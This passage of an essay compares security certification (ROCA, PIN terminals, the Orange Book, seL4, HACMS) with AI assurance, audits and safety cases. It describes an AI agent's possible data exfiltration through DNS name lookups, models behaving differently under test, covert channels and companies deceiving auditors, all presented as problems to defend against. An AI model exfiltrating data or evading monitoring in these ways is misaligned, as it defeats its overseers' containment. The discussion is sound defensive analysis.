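*M* is a fixed product of small primes, "mod" means the remainder after division, and only *k* and *a* vary. A number built this way is never divisible by the small primes in *M*, so the chip spends less time on unsuitable candidates. But the pattern leaves far fewer possible primes. According to Ansper (2017), an attacker can simplify *M* until about 17 billion values of *a* remain, and needs a fifth of a second to test each one. Estimates of the time needed to break a 2,048-bit key range from under 100 to about 140 years on a single processor core. With 10,000 rented cores, it would take about five days at most.

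The evaluation included the library. The certificates of two affected chips name it and its version, and Patel notes that such chips had claimed resistance to attackers with high attack potential. The laboratories' detailed reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how closely anyone examined the way the library constructed primes. Ordinary tests would have found nothing wrong, because the keys worked and the factors were prime. The chip's random numbers would probably have passed a test too, since the library lost the randomness only afterwards. ISO/IEC 15408 does not cover the mathematical strength of cryptographic algorithms, so it may have been unclear who should check the construction of the primes.

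An evaluator with ten keys and a calculator could have found the flaw by dividing each key's *N* by 11 and checking the remainder, but no list of tests included that step. The number 65537 leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11, and its powers leave only 1 or 10. Every affected *N* therefore leaves 1 or 10 as well, whereas an ordinary *N* does so about one time in five. The chance that ten ordinary keys would all do so is about one in ten million.

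The flaw spread because certified products build on one another. According to the researchers' notice, CRoCS's *Public disclosure*, the flaw affected chips made as early as 2012. Nemec and colleagues estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were vulnerable. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that refer to the products those 16 cover, though not every reference means that one product contains the other.

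Estonia's identity cards were among the affected products. An Austrian provider warned all EU member states in June 2017 but named two other card products. The Estonian card used a different certified chip with the same library. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections with online voting. It blocked the affected cards on 3 November, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017), and officials reported no evidence of identity theft.

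Before ROCA, Bernstein and colleagues had broken 184 keys from government-issued smart cards that the manufacturer also advertised as certified. The cards' random-number generator fell far short of the standard.

AI products can inherit flaws in the same way. If a hundred companies build on one base model and rely on one evaluation of it, a backdoor that the evaluators missed reaches all of them. A searchable record of which product contains which model would at least show whom to warn.

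### A payment terminal and a paperclip

A second well-known failure involved the terminals where shoppers type their PINs. For *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) bought two common British models online for less than $20 each. One was the Ingenico i3300, whose designers had protected the terminal's own cryptographic keys well, with a switch to detect opening, a layer of sensors to detect drilling and a processor sealed in resin.

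The customer's data had much less protection. The line between the terminal and the card carried the PIN and the card details unencrypted. A compartment at the back, meant for expansion cards, gave access to the circuit board. An attacker could cut a small hole in the compartment's plastic wall, push a bent paperclip through and touch the line. A recorder would fit in the same compartment, hidden from customers. With the data, a criminal could make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw cash abroad. Drimer and colleagues tried the attack in a London shop and read a journalist's PIN without setting off the alarm.

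The profile for these terminals required them to resist the addition of any device for tapping PINs, so the Ingenico terminal did not meet it. The terminal was not certified, although Patel says it was. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) found that a licensed laboratory had evaluated it but that no government body had reviewed the work or issued a certificate. APACS, the British banks' trade association, ran its own scheme and described approved terminals as "Common Criteria evaluated". APACS refused to release the report or name the laboratory.

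Nobody outside the scheme therefore knows what the laboratory tested. Drimer and colleagues found that most of the protective measures worked as intended and blamed the failure on their poor integration. A laboratory could have confirmed each measure separately without following the PIN along its whole route. The case is weak evidence against full certification, but it shows that the label "evaluated" gives little assurance when the evaluation is unsupervised. Because the criteria are public, an AI company could also advertise its model as "evaluated" without supervision.

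Murdoch and colleagues also describe a certified device that failed because of a flaw outside the boundary of its evaluation. The IBM 4758, which banks used to store cryptographic keys, had the highest rating under FIPS 140, a separate American standard. It was built so that no single person could extract the most sensitive keys, and it would export a 112-bit key only under another 112-bit key. But its software let a user join two separate 56-bit keys into one 112-bit key. An attacker could find each half by trying every possibility, which took about two days in 2001, and then decrypt everything exported under the combined key. The evaluation had covered the hardware and core software, but not the software that was supposed to enforce these restrictions.

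### Who chooses the laboratory

Anderson and Fuloria, in *Certification and Evaluation*, explain such failures by economic incentives. In their example, half the used cars in a market are worth $2,000 and half $1,000. Buyers cannot tell them apart and would offer about $1,500, so owners of good cars stop selling and mostly bad cars remain. A certificate can prevent this only if a good product can obtain it more cheaply than a bad one.

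Under Common Criteria, the seller chooses and pays the laboratory that evaluates its product. Sellers prefer laboratories that ask fewer questions or finish sooner, so strict laboratories risk losing customers. Under the Orange Book, the US National Security Agency evaluated products itself and had no such reason to please sellers. Use of the Orange Book declined partly because these evaluations were so slow.

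Supervision by national bodies should counter this, since they can withdraw a laboratory's licence. Anderson and Fuloria knew of no case in which one had done so, and Murdoch and colleagues reported the same three years later, adding that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business. The authorities could reply that they correct a laboratory's work long before its licence is at stake, which would explain the lack of withdrawals equally well.

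The argument gives a good reason for suspicion, but the evidence for it consists of cases and complaints. Researchers could test it by comparing how many serious flaws later appeared in similar products evaluated by different laboratories. They could also give two laboratories the same product with flaws planted in it.

Incentives also depend on who bears the loss. Banks approved the payment terminals and shops bought them, but customers whose PINs were stolen often had to prove they had not been careless. Similarly, an employer would choose an AI recruitment system, but rejected applicants would bear much of the harm. Some proposals for auditing frontier AI developers therefore try to limit the developer's influence over the auditor.

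### Nine types of failure

Patel examines the documents and tests that laboratory staff handle during an evaluation and classifies failures into nine types. These cover the period from the first draft of the security target to the years after certification.

*Patel's nine types; the last column is the author's assessment*

| Where it fails | What goes wrong | Effect of a learned component |
|---|---|---|
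| Scope of the security target | The boundary is too wide or too narrow, or assumptions replace too many claims | Worse: leaving the model out is the easiest choice |
| Conformance to a profile | The product lacks something the profile demands | Little change until an AI profile is in use |
| Claimed requirements | The product behaves differently from its claims | Worse: a claim can hold for one wording and fail for the next |
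| Evidence | Documents and test records cannot support the verdict | Worse: one result says little, so evaluators need many runs |
| Cryptography | Claims rest on libraries and chips that the company did not build | Little change |
| Functional tests | Tests reach less of the product than the certificate suggests | Worse: nobody can list all the behaviour to test |
| Vulnerability analysis | Buyers mistake a limited search for a thorough attack | Worse: new attacks need only new wording |
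| Guidance | Instructions do not lead to the certified configuration | Little change |
| Drift after certification | The product and its settings change, but the certificate does not | Much worse: every new set of weights is a new version |

Patel traces seven of the nine to decisions or habits that a company can change by itself. For example, a security target may list twelve cipher suites when the product offers only nine, because somebody copied an older model's list. The company could catch this by running the published tests before it pays a laboratory. The other two, vulnerability analysis and drift, come from the evaluation method, which is to examine one version for a limited time. Both are worse for AI, and better preparation by AI companies would not remove them.

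The classification has limits because Patel worked at only one laboratory, under the American scheme, from 2019 to 2021, and gives no figures on how often each type occurs. Patel also says that vulnerability analysis was furthest from this practical experience, so the account of that type, which matters a great deal for AI, is the least direct. Client confidentiality rules out examples from the laboratory, but Patel supports each type with public documents.

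### Five months for a six-week model

Evaluations take months or even years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Janovsky and colleagues (2023). Patel (2026) gives similar figures. Young's *Lecture 80* gives figures by assurance level, with four to six months and $100,000 to $170,000 for EAL2, and one to two years and $300,000 to $750,000 for EAL4. The lecture is undated, but it puts membership of the recognition arrangement at 26 countries, while *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) puts it at 31 by March 2021. Young's figures are therefore older, and the prices are probably too low for today.

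A company that replaces its model every six weeks would never have an EAL2 certificate for its current version, because certification takes five months, or about 22 weeks. By the time the first certificate arrived, the company would have released three newer versions, and customers would have stopped receiving the certified one 16 weeks earlier. Evaluating every version would mean about nine evaluations a year, with three or four in progress at any time, and would cost $0.9 million to $1.5 million a year at Young's prices.

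*Author's calculation for a model replaced every six weeks*

| Check of each new version | Time needed | Newer versions out when it ends | Share of the six weeks with a valid result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full evaluation at EAL4 | 52 weeks | 8 | None |
| Full evaluation at EAL2 | 22 weeks | 3 | None |
| Repeated tests with expert attacks | 2 weeks | None | 67 per cent |
| Automated tests only | 1 day | None | 98 per cent |

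The company could hold back each version until it was certified, but customers would then always use a model five to six and a half months old. Repairs would also have to wait. Whenever a repair required further training, customers would have to choose between certified and repaired software, as owners of certified routers sometimes do.

### Keeping the evidence current

One reply is to have the protection profile prescribe every test in advance, so that the developer can run the same tests on each new version and automate much of the work. If the company ran ten messages at a time and each took a second, it could run the 30,000 that would support a claim of fewer than one leak in 10,000 in less than an hour. However, it would need new messages for each version in case it had trained the model on the old ones. Fixed tests also share the weakness that ROCA exposed, because nobody runs tests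 that are not on the list.

A second approach is to evaluate how the developer makes changes. ISO 9569 extends a Common Criteria evaluation to the developer's patch management, so that later patches need less scrutiny. According to the ICCC programme, a certifier from the German certification body and the head of a laboratory were to report on their experience with it at the Rome conference on 1 October. Patel advises companies to design products so that patches touch the evaluated functions as little as possible. This is easier to do for the program that checks an AI agent's refunds than for the model, because training the model further has side effects.

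The German body also offers certification in a fixed time, which makes delays more predictable, but that time is still too long if it exceeds the life of the model.

Certification bodies can also monitor products after certifying them, and Canada's programme was due to present its monitoring at the same conference. Monitoring can reveal a new flaw or an outdated version sooner, but someone still has to decide what happens to the certificate. Patel suggests a command that makes a device report whether it is still in its certified configuration. A hosted AI service could similarly publish a fingerprint of the weights in use, although customers would have to trust the provider to report the right one.

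The most direct proposal for AI is *Evidence-centric certification maintenance for learning-enabled systems under continuous change*, a 2025 preprint by Lopez-Flores and Muñoz. According to Patel, their method keeps the evidence behind a certificate up to date as a learning system changes. Patel regards the preprint as early work that covers maintenance but not what a developer should claim.

To keep the evidence for the customer-service agent current, the company would need to record which parts of the product each piece of evidence depends on. If the model changed, the tests of the refund limit would still be valid, but every measurement of what the model says would not. Programs could repeat most of those measurements within a day, but a search by skilled attackers might take two of the six weeks. The company could release the new version before that search finished, provided that it told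 customers the result was pending and could return to the previous model if the attackers succeeded.

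## The VAX security kernel and seL4, built for the highest assurance

Skilled attackers searching a system find only the flaws they think to look for. For small programs, a mathematical proof provides stronger evidence. It covers every possible input, so nobody has to guess which ones an attacker will try. Engineers have been trying to give operating systems this kind of assurance since the 1970s.

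### The Orange Book and its top class

An operating system's kernel controls the whole machine and decides which program may use which memory, file or device. In 1972 a panel advising the US Air Force proposed that one mechanism should check every access to information, under the same conditions that NIST now sets for mediated access. Engineers call a kernel built on this plan a security kernel.

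The Air Force wanted to keep classified files on computers that people without clearance also used. It needed mandatory access control, in which the system labels each file with a classification and each user with a clearance. A user with access to secret data cannot copy it into a file that colleagues with a lower clearance can read. Under the more familiar discretionary access control, users decide who can access their files.

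The US Defense Department published the Orange Book in August 1983, and the National Security Agency (NSA) began evaluating commercial products against the book's classes. The counts below come from a table in Lipner (2015), *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*.

*Orange Book evaluations, 1984–1998, including repeated evaluations of the same product*

| Class | Main demand | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
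| C1 | Users can protect their own files | 1 |
| C2 | Control and logging for each individual user | 32 |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory access control | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | A formal demonstration that the specification fits the model | 4 |

Even at A1, the developer had to prove only the design, by showing with an NSA-approved proof tool that the system's specification was consistent with the security policy. Drafts of the Orange Book contained a higher class, A2, which would have extended the proof to the source code and required developers with security clearances. The final version reduced A2 to a speculative section because proving code was too slow. In one early project, specialists verified two to six lines per working day, and fewer than 200 people could do such work.

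Critics objected that proving a design gives no reason to trust a program until someone shows that the program implements that design. Defenders answered that proofs about code are irrelevant if the specification is wrong, and that a manufacturer would be three or four versions ahead by the time a complete proof was ready. AI developers now have the same problem with much simpler checks.

### Digital's kernel for the VAX

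Digital Equipment, one of the largest American computer makers, spent most of the 1980s building a security kernel for its VAX computers, aiming for class A1. *A Retrospective on the VAX VMM Security Kernel* (Karger et al., 1991) describes the work. The kernel made one VAX behave like several separate computers, called virtual machines. A customer could run Digital's existing operating systems, VMS and Ultrix, in different virtual machines, one for secret work and another for unclassified work. Since the kernel controlled all traffic between the virtual machines, neither operating system had to be trustworthy. The mediator that checks an AI agent's refunds uses the same design.

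Sharing a machine creates covert channels, which carry information through effects not intended for communication. A program in the secret virtual machine could keep the disk busy to signal a one and leave it idle to signal a zero, while a program in the unclassified machine read the signal by timing its own disk requests. Digital's engineers made the clocks that programs could read slightly irregular, which made these signals slow and unreliable. Removing the channels altogether was impractical because the virtual machines had to share the hardware.

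The kernel was fast enough for its developers to do much of their own work in virtual machines running on it. Digital nevertheless cancelled it in 1990, before its evaluation was complete. Lipner, who led the project, says the market was too small.

The NSA had expected manufacturers to begin at C2, add mandatory controls for B1 and then move to the higher classes as demand grew, but few customers wanted the more secure systems. Commercial buyers had no use for mandatory controls, and an experiment at the Naval Research Laboratory found that an email system built on the standard model of mandatory controls was almost unusable. Designers could make such systems practical by exempting certain trusted programs from the rules, but every exemption weakened the mathematical argument for the system's security. By the end of the decade the NSA was promoting "C2 by '92", and government policy required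 agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, a much lower requirement than Digital's product was designed to meet.

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book failed to create a supply of high-assurance systems and that its negative effects outweighed its positive ones. He adds that by the late 1990s evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. This is a serious criticism of evaluation in general, but it provides little evidence about products built for A1, because 61 of the 76 evaluations were at B1 or below. Digital's cancellation of the VAX security kernel doesn't show that the kernel was insecure either, since it never reached the market.

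### seL4 and the proof of its code

In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research centre, reported that they had proved a complete kernel correct down to its source code. This was the part of A2 that had seemed out of reach. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning it manages only memory, processor time and messages between programs. Device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs, so there is much less code to prove correct.

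| Item | Approximate size or effort |
|---|---|
| Kernel code in the language C | 8,700 lines |
| Assembly code, outside the proof | 600 lines |
| Top-level specification | 4,900 lines |
| Proof | 200,000 lines |
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| Proving it, including new tools and methods | 20 person-years |

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The top-level specification describes what each request to the kernel does. The second adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third is the C code. The team proved that each lower description allows only behaviour that the one above it allows. A program called Isabelle checked all 200,000 lines of the proof, so readers have to trust Isabelle's small core but not the people who wrote the proof.

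Each line of C required about 23 lines of proof and half a working day. Excluding the roughly nine person-years spent on general tools, the team verified three to four lines a day, within the range specialists achieved in the early 1980s. The seL4 proof covers far more than those early proofs did, so researchers had become more productive, although the time spent per line does not reflect this.

Verifying the C code exposed 144 bugs, after testing and trial use had found 16. The finished proof rules out whole types of error, including buffer overflows, which are still among the most common flaws in certified products. Later proofs showed that a correctly configured seL4 stops one program from altering or reading another's data without permission.

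The 2009 proof of seL4 depends on the assumption that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware work correctly. A later proof about the compiled program removed the assumption about the compiler for one type of processor. The hardware assumption can fail in ways that reading the code would not reveal. On some memory chips, for example, repeatedly reading one row of cells changes bits in the rows next to it.

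The proof also doesn't cover timing, so one program could still use timing to signal to another, which Digital's engineers had tried to make difficult. Patel lists TPM-Fail and Minerva among the flaws that researchers found in products certified at high assurance levels. Both let an attacker work out secret keys by measuring how long a device took to produce signatures.

seL4 itself does not appear to hold a Common Criteria certificate. Its proof goes beyond what EAL7 asks for, because that level requires a formal specification and design but no formal proof that the source code implements them. A certificate would also cover matters outside the proof, such as delivery and manuals, but somebody would have to pay for the evaluation. A government department that may buy only certified products cannot accept the proof as a substitute, however much stronger it is on the point it covers.

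### Rebuilt aircraft under attack

Between 2012 and 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA funded a practical trial of such methods, the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). In *The HACMS program*, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) describe how research teams rebuilt the software of several vehicles and gave the vehicles to professional testers. The assumed attacker works remotely but knows everything about the system, including its source code.

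The testers first spent six weeks on the original vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in every one. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, set it to ignore its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and flew the aircraft themselves.

The researchers then replaced the quadcopter's software piece by piece. They wrote a new programming language, Ivory, that prevents errors in the use of memory, and used it for the flight controls and the radio link. In this first phase, the aircraft ran on a small operating system called eChronos. After 16 months it had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, and the team had proved three properties of the whole system:

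- No input can cause the memory errors on which many attacks rely.
- The aircraft discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- Every valid message that reaches the aircraft eventually takes effect at the motor controller.

The testers returned for another six weeks, again with the source code and design documents, and failed to disrupt the aircraft by radio.

seL4 came in with the second phase. The testers now started with full control of a Linux system in a virtual machine on board the quadcopter, and could not get from there into the flight controls. The researchers also applied the approach to an unmanned Boeing helicopter. In one flight, hostile camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked its central computer. They took over some subsystems but did not affect safe flight.

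Fisher and colleagues excluded physical attacks and attacks on the hardware. Jamming could still stop messages from arriving, because the third property covers only messages that arrive. At the end of the first phase, the rebuilt quadcopter had only about 80 per cent of the original's satellite waypoint navigation.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The original quadcopter had almost no protection against unauthorized access, so a conventionally programmed credential check would also have stopped the first attack. No second team carefully rebuilt the same aircraft without proofs, which would have been the natural comparison.

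Six weeks is also a short time for a military opponent. On ISO/IEC's scale of attack potential, six weeks scores 7 points and expert skill adds 6. Knowledge of the source code adds nothing because the code is public. The total before counting equipment is 13 points, which is still in the enhanced-basic band. The testers' failure is therefore weak evidence that a team working for a year would also fail. The proofs hold however long an attacker works, but they cover only the three properties and depend on the assumptions about hardware.

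### A proved boundary around a model

An AI agent in a sandbox is in much the same position as the testers who started inside the Linux system. The company that sells the customer-service agent could run the sandbox and the mediator as separate programs on seL4, and would have a proof that the model cannot alter the mediator's memory. The company could also prove the mediator correct, which at half a day per line would take a little over two person-years for a mediator of 1,000 lines.

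If the specification had capped each customer's refunds at 200 dollars in 30 days, such a proof would have revealed the flaw that let two simultaneous refunds exceed the limit. For the earlier 400 refunds, a proof would have confirmed only that the mediator followed its rules.

Hardware is a further difficulty for large models. seL4's proof assumes that devices cannot write to memory on their own, or that other hardware restricts where they can write. The graphics processors that run most large models constantly exchange data with memory this way, and their drivers are far larger than seL4. Proving that software correct would be a much bigger task than the Australian team's proof of seL4.

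A developer could avoid it by putting the proved software on a separate small computer and routing every connection from the model's machines through it. The proof would then not depend on the graphics processors, although the developer would have to check that no other cable or radio link leads out. This arrangement would suit a training site where an agent needs access to a few test services. It would be less useful for an agent that browses the whole web, because someone has to list the allowed connections, and a harmful request may look like a harmless one.

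### What a proof about the model would have to state

seL4 has a 4,900-line specification of what the kernel should do in every situation, but nobody has a comparable specification for a language model that advises customers.

Even for operating systems, people found it hard to agree on what terms meant. The Orange Book required C2 systems to control access to "named objects" such as files. Its drafters knew what they meant, but the manufacturers and evaluators who had to apply it were soon arguing over whether a communication channel between two programs was a named object. Lipner reports that their online forum collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. In one entry, "security relevant" covers anything that "the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Terms such as "honest" or "harmful" would be harder to agree on.

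*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to extend proof to AI systems without describing everything a model should say. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is correct, a verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or at least puts a bound on the probability that it fails.

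Suppose an AI system controls the switches in an electricity grid. The world model contains the equations for current and voltage, and the specification says that no line may overheat. Before the AI system changes a switch, it must supply a proof that every line will stay within its limit. A small conventional program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. The AI system can be as large and opaque as its developer likes, because nobody has to trust it to act safely.

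The argument for this is that testing is weak. A capable model may meet situations after release that nobody could have set up in a test, and it may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. A proof does not depend on choosing the right tests, and a second party can check it without repeating the work of producing it.

The main objection is that such a proof is only as good as the world model. For more than a century, engineers have measured how power lines heat up, but they have no equations for how a customer will react to advice about a faulty heater or what a stranger will do with a recipe from a model. A cautious world model can allow for many possible reactions, but then the verifier will block most useful actions too, because some reaction to nearly any sentence leads to harm. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that building good world models is a large research problem.

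seL4 also relies on a world model, the assumption that the processor works correctly, so the objection applies to it too. But manufacturers describe a processor's behaviour in detail, and millions of users would notice most departures from that description. The proposal therefore looks sound for grids, factory controls and payments, where the harm is measurable and the mechanism is known, but the objection remains unanswered for open-ended conversation.

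### Proofs written by AI

Where a specification exists, proof has been getting easier. Fisher and colleagues cite an experiment with programs that solve logical formulas, a basic tool for automated proof. On the same computer, the best program of 2002 needed about 1,000 seconds for 80 competition problems, and the best of 2011 needed 40 seconds. They also quote Amazon engineers who turned to formal methods because testing could not find the rare errors in their distributed systems.

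Language models may reduce the cost much further. Their unreliability matters less for proofs than for most work because a proof checker rejects any faulty step, so a company can let a model try a thousand times and keep the one attempt that passes.

Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues measured how often this succeeds in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025). They gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny automates much of the proof, while Lean requires the programmer to write more of it. The tasks also differed between languages, so the figures can't be used to rank the languages. On an older set of Dafny tasks, where the models only had to complete the proof, the best result had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. Models have improved since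 2025, so today's success rates are probably higher.

Most of these tasks are short programs, whereas much of the work on seL4 went into properties that connect all parts of the kernel. In early 2026, Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, reported a larger example in which Anthropic's model Claude, with little human guidance, rewrote the widely used compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. De Moura has an interest in Lean's success, but anyone with the files can run the checker on the proof.

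Neither result shows how many person-years of work a complete verified product would take, which is the figure to compare with seL4's. If models can also repair a proof after each change to a program, a company could update the proof of its mediator within a six-week release cycle. That would resolve the old complaint that the product changes before its proof is finished.

The specification would then take most of the remaining human effort. The theorem about zlib is short and easy to read, but a program that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy it. An AI system that writes the program, the specification and the proof could accidentally produce an equally empty guarantee, and the checker would accept it. The company should have someone other than that system write the specification, or at least read it and look for useless programs that would satisfy it.

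## Independent audits of frontier AI developers

A certificate or a proof covers one product, but a frontier AI developer runs many models at once, some of which it never sells. The agents that reached other companies' systems in 2026 did so during the developers' own tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that outside auditors examine the whole company. The auditors would use information that the company does not publish to verify its claims about safety and security, and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards.

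The authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that assess AI models and would gain work if such audits became common.

### Why audit the whole company

Brundage and colleagues set out eight auditing principles. They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots.

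They also want auditors to judge the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one part can lead to a wrong conclusion about the rest. They call this an abstraction error. An auditor may find the public chatbot well controlled and never see an internal version with wider permissions. The company may relax a filter after the tests. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when it works through a long chain of tool calls. Good security on the public service is also little evidence that the machines holding the weights are secure.

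Auditors would examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Suppose a company has 10,000 processors, which can supply 7.2 million processor-hours in 30 days, but its records account for only 6.5 million. The other 700,000 hours may be idle time or an undisclosed training run. Governance records and interviews help the auditor decide how far to trust the company's other documents.

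According to other principles, auditors need deep access under secure conditions, for example on company premises and devices. They should be independent experts who follow a standard process but choose their own tests, and they should record enough for another auditor to check the result. Their report should state its scope, level of assurance and reasoning, with a shortened version for the public if the full text contains secrets.

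Audit conclusions should remain valid only while their stated assumptions hold. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as safety culture once or twice a year and examine major releases and incidents as they occur. Software would monitor settings that can change daily.

### Four levels of assurance

The remaining principle is that every audit should state how much confidence it supports. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

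| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
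| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, safety cases, records of decisions; staff from several departments | The company's own tests are reproducible, and it followed its release rules for this model | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, relevant internal messages, any process or decision | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
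| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from the hardware; sites and staff at short notice | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, and thought the two higher levels might follow during 2027 if companies and others invested soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

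*Author's comparison of the two scales*

| | Evaluation assurance levels | AI Assurance Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One version of a product, within a stated boundary | The company's models, hardware and governance; mainly one system at AAL-1 |
| Evidence | Design documents, tests and attempted attacks; source code from EAL4 | Tests of models, internal records and interviews; extensive continuous monitoring from AAL-3 |
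| Independence | The developer chooses and pays a laboratory, which a certification body supervises | Disclosure of conflicts at AAL-1; accreditation and cooling-off periods from AAL-2; payment from another source from AAL-3 |
| Expiry | A fixed date, usually within five years under EUCC; changes need a review | When a stated assumption no longer holds |

Evaluators ask the developer for more evidence at higher EALs. Auditors do the same at higher AALs, but they also rely less on the developer's word, and by AAL-4 they account for the possibility that the company is actively trying to cheat.

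Unlike RAND's security levels, AALs and EALs do not measure how secure the evaluated object is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. If companies advertised "AAL-3" without the auditor's conclusion, customers would probably misread it, just as buyers misread "EAL4".

### An assurance case and a doubt that defeats it

From AAL-2 upwards, auditors would examine the company's safety cases. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". Engineers in safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI companies did.

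Suppose a company wants to train an agent on programming tasks. In its safety case, the company claims that the agent cannot send anything to a computer outside the training cluster. The argument is that all outgoing connections pass through one gateway, which refuses them all. As evidence, the company has a cabling diagram, the gateway's rules, and a report by testers who tried 500 times to connect to outside computers from inside the agent's environment and failed each time.

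A reader then raises the concern that the agent could send out data by hiding it in invented website names. When a program looks up a website's address, the cluster's name server passes the website's name to name servers outside the cluster. At 100 bytes per name, the agent could send a 1,000-byte password file in ten lookups. The testers had not tried this because lookups do not go through the gateway.

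All the evidence is accurate, but the claim is false. Engineers call such a doubt a defeater. The company can remove it by making the name server answer only from a fixed internal list and then having the testers also try lookups. It should record the doubt and its resolution in the safety case so that an engineer who later wants to reconnect the name server can see why the company disconnected it.

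Writing out the argument is useful because a reader can challenge its individual steps. A reader with only the test report would have seen 500 failed attempts and had little reason to ask about name servers.

### Lessons from aircraft

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) compares the engineering of critical systems such as flight controls with AI safety frameworks, which set out how developers plan to manage severe risks. Bloomfield and Rushby see three main ways AI assurance can fail: it may address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the risks it does address, or communicate its claims badly.

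They divide the traditional process into eight steps. Engineers

1. describe the environment in which the system will work
2. state what the system should do there
3. look for hazards, meaning circumstances that could lead to harm
4. write safety requirements
5. check that these requirements deal with all the hazards
6. specify how the system will work
7. verify that the design and the finished system meet the safety requirements
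8. set out the whole argument in an assurance case.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has had an accident because step 7 failed, although engineers verify aircraft software mostly by reviewing, analysing and testing the code. They trace the failures to step 5 and the steps before it. In the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, software responded to a faulty reading from a single sensor, a hazard the engineers had not dealt with. The invented companies' source cap and 50-dollar refund limit failed in the same way.

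AI makes almost every step harder. Nobody understands in detail how a trained model works, which affects steps 6 and 7. A general-purpose model also has no fixed environment, so much of steps 1 to 5 falls to the companies that build products on it. The US Federal Aviation Administration avoids this problem by certifying only aircraft, engines and propellers, and judging software as part of a particular aircraft.

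Bloomfield and Rushby criticise the frameworks they examined for relying on weak methods such as red-teaming and for correcting a model's faults by adjusting the same model, which they compare to a "fox guarding the henhouse". They recommend a separate guard that engineers can check thoroughly, much like the mediator in the customer-service agent. They also consider the risk analysis too narrow. The international commitments from Seoul in 2024 focused on malicious users of very capable future systems, but mediocre AI could cause unemployment and worse work without malice. Even the proposal for guaranteed safe AI explicitly covers only three of the eight steps, and leaves out hazard analysis, the check on requirements and the assurance case.

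They admit that their approach is difficult to apply to general-purpose models. It should be easier to apply during training than after release, because a developer controls the training cluster and can describe it in detail. A safety case for a training run can therefore start from a known environment, which no developer has for a public chatbot.

### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines for safety cases and argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and a scoring program rewards good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

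*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes a procedure that uses a safety case covering the model's training, its containment and the monitoring of its behaviour. Another member of staff looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk, to which the training team has to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. If nobody responds to a priority alarm in time, the run pauses automatically.

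The dissenting report is a sensible way to look for defeaters, but its writer depends on the same company for salary and promotion. The guidelines therefore also call for giving auditors enough access to verify the case.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. The company also considered it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

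### Promises and law

*Audit commitments and duties in 2026*

| Measure | Who it applies to | Role of outsiders | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for safety cases | OpenAI | Auditors can verify the cases | Company policy |
| Pledges on embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Assessors work inside the company | Voluntary |
| White House accord | Six technology companies | An external auditor or evaluator checks the safeguards | Not enforceable |
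| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Large frontier developers | Independent yearly audits from 2028 | Binding |

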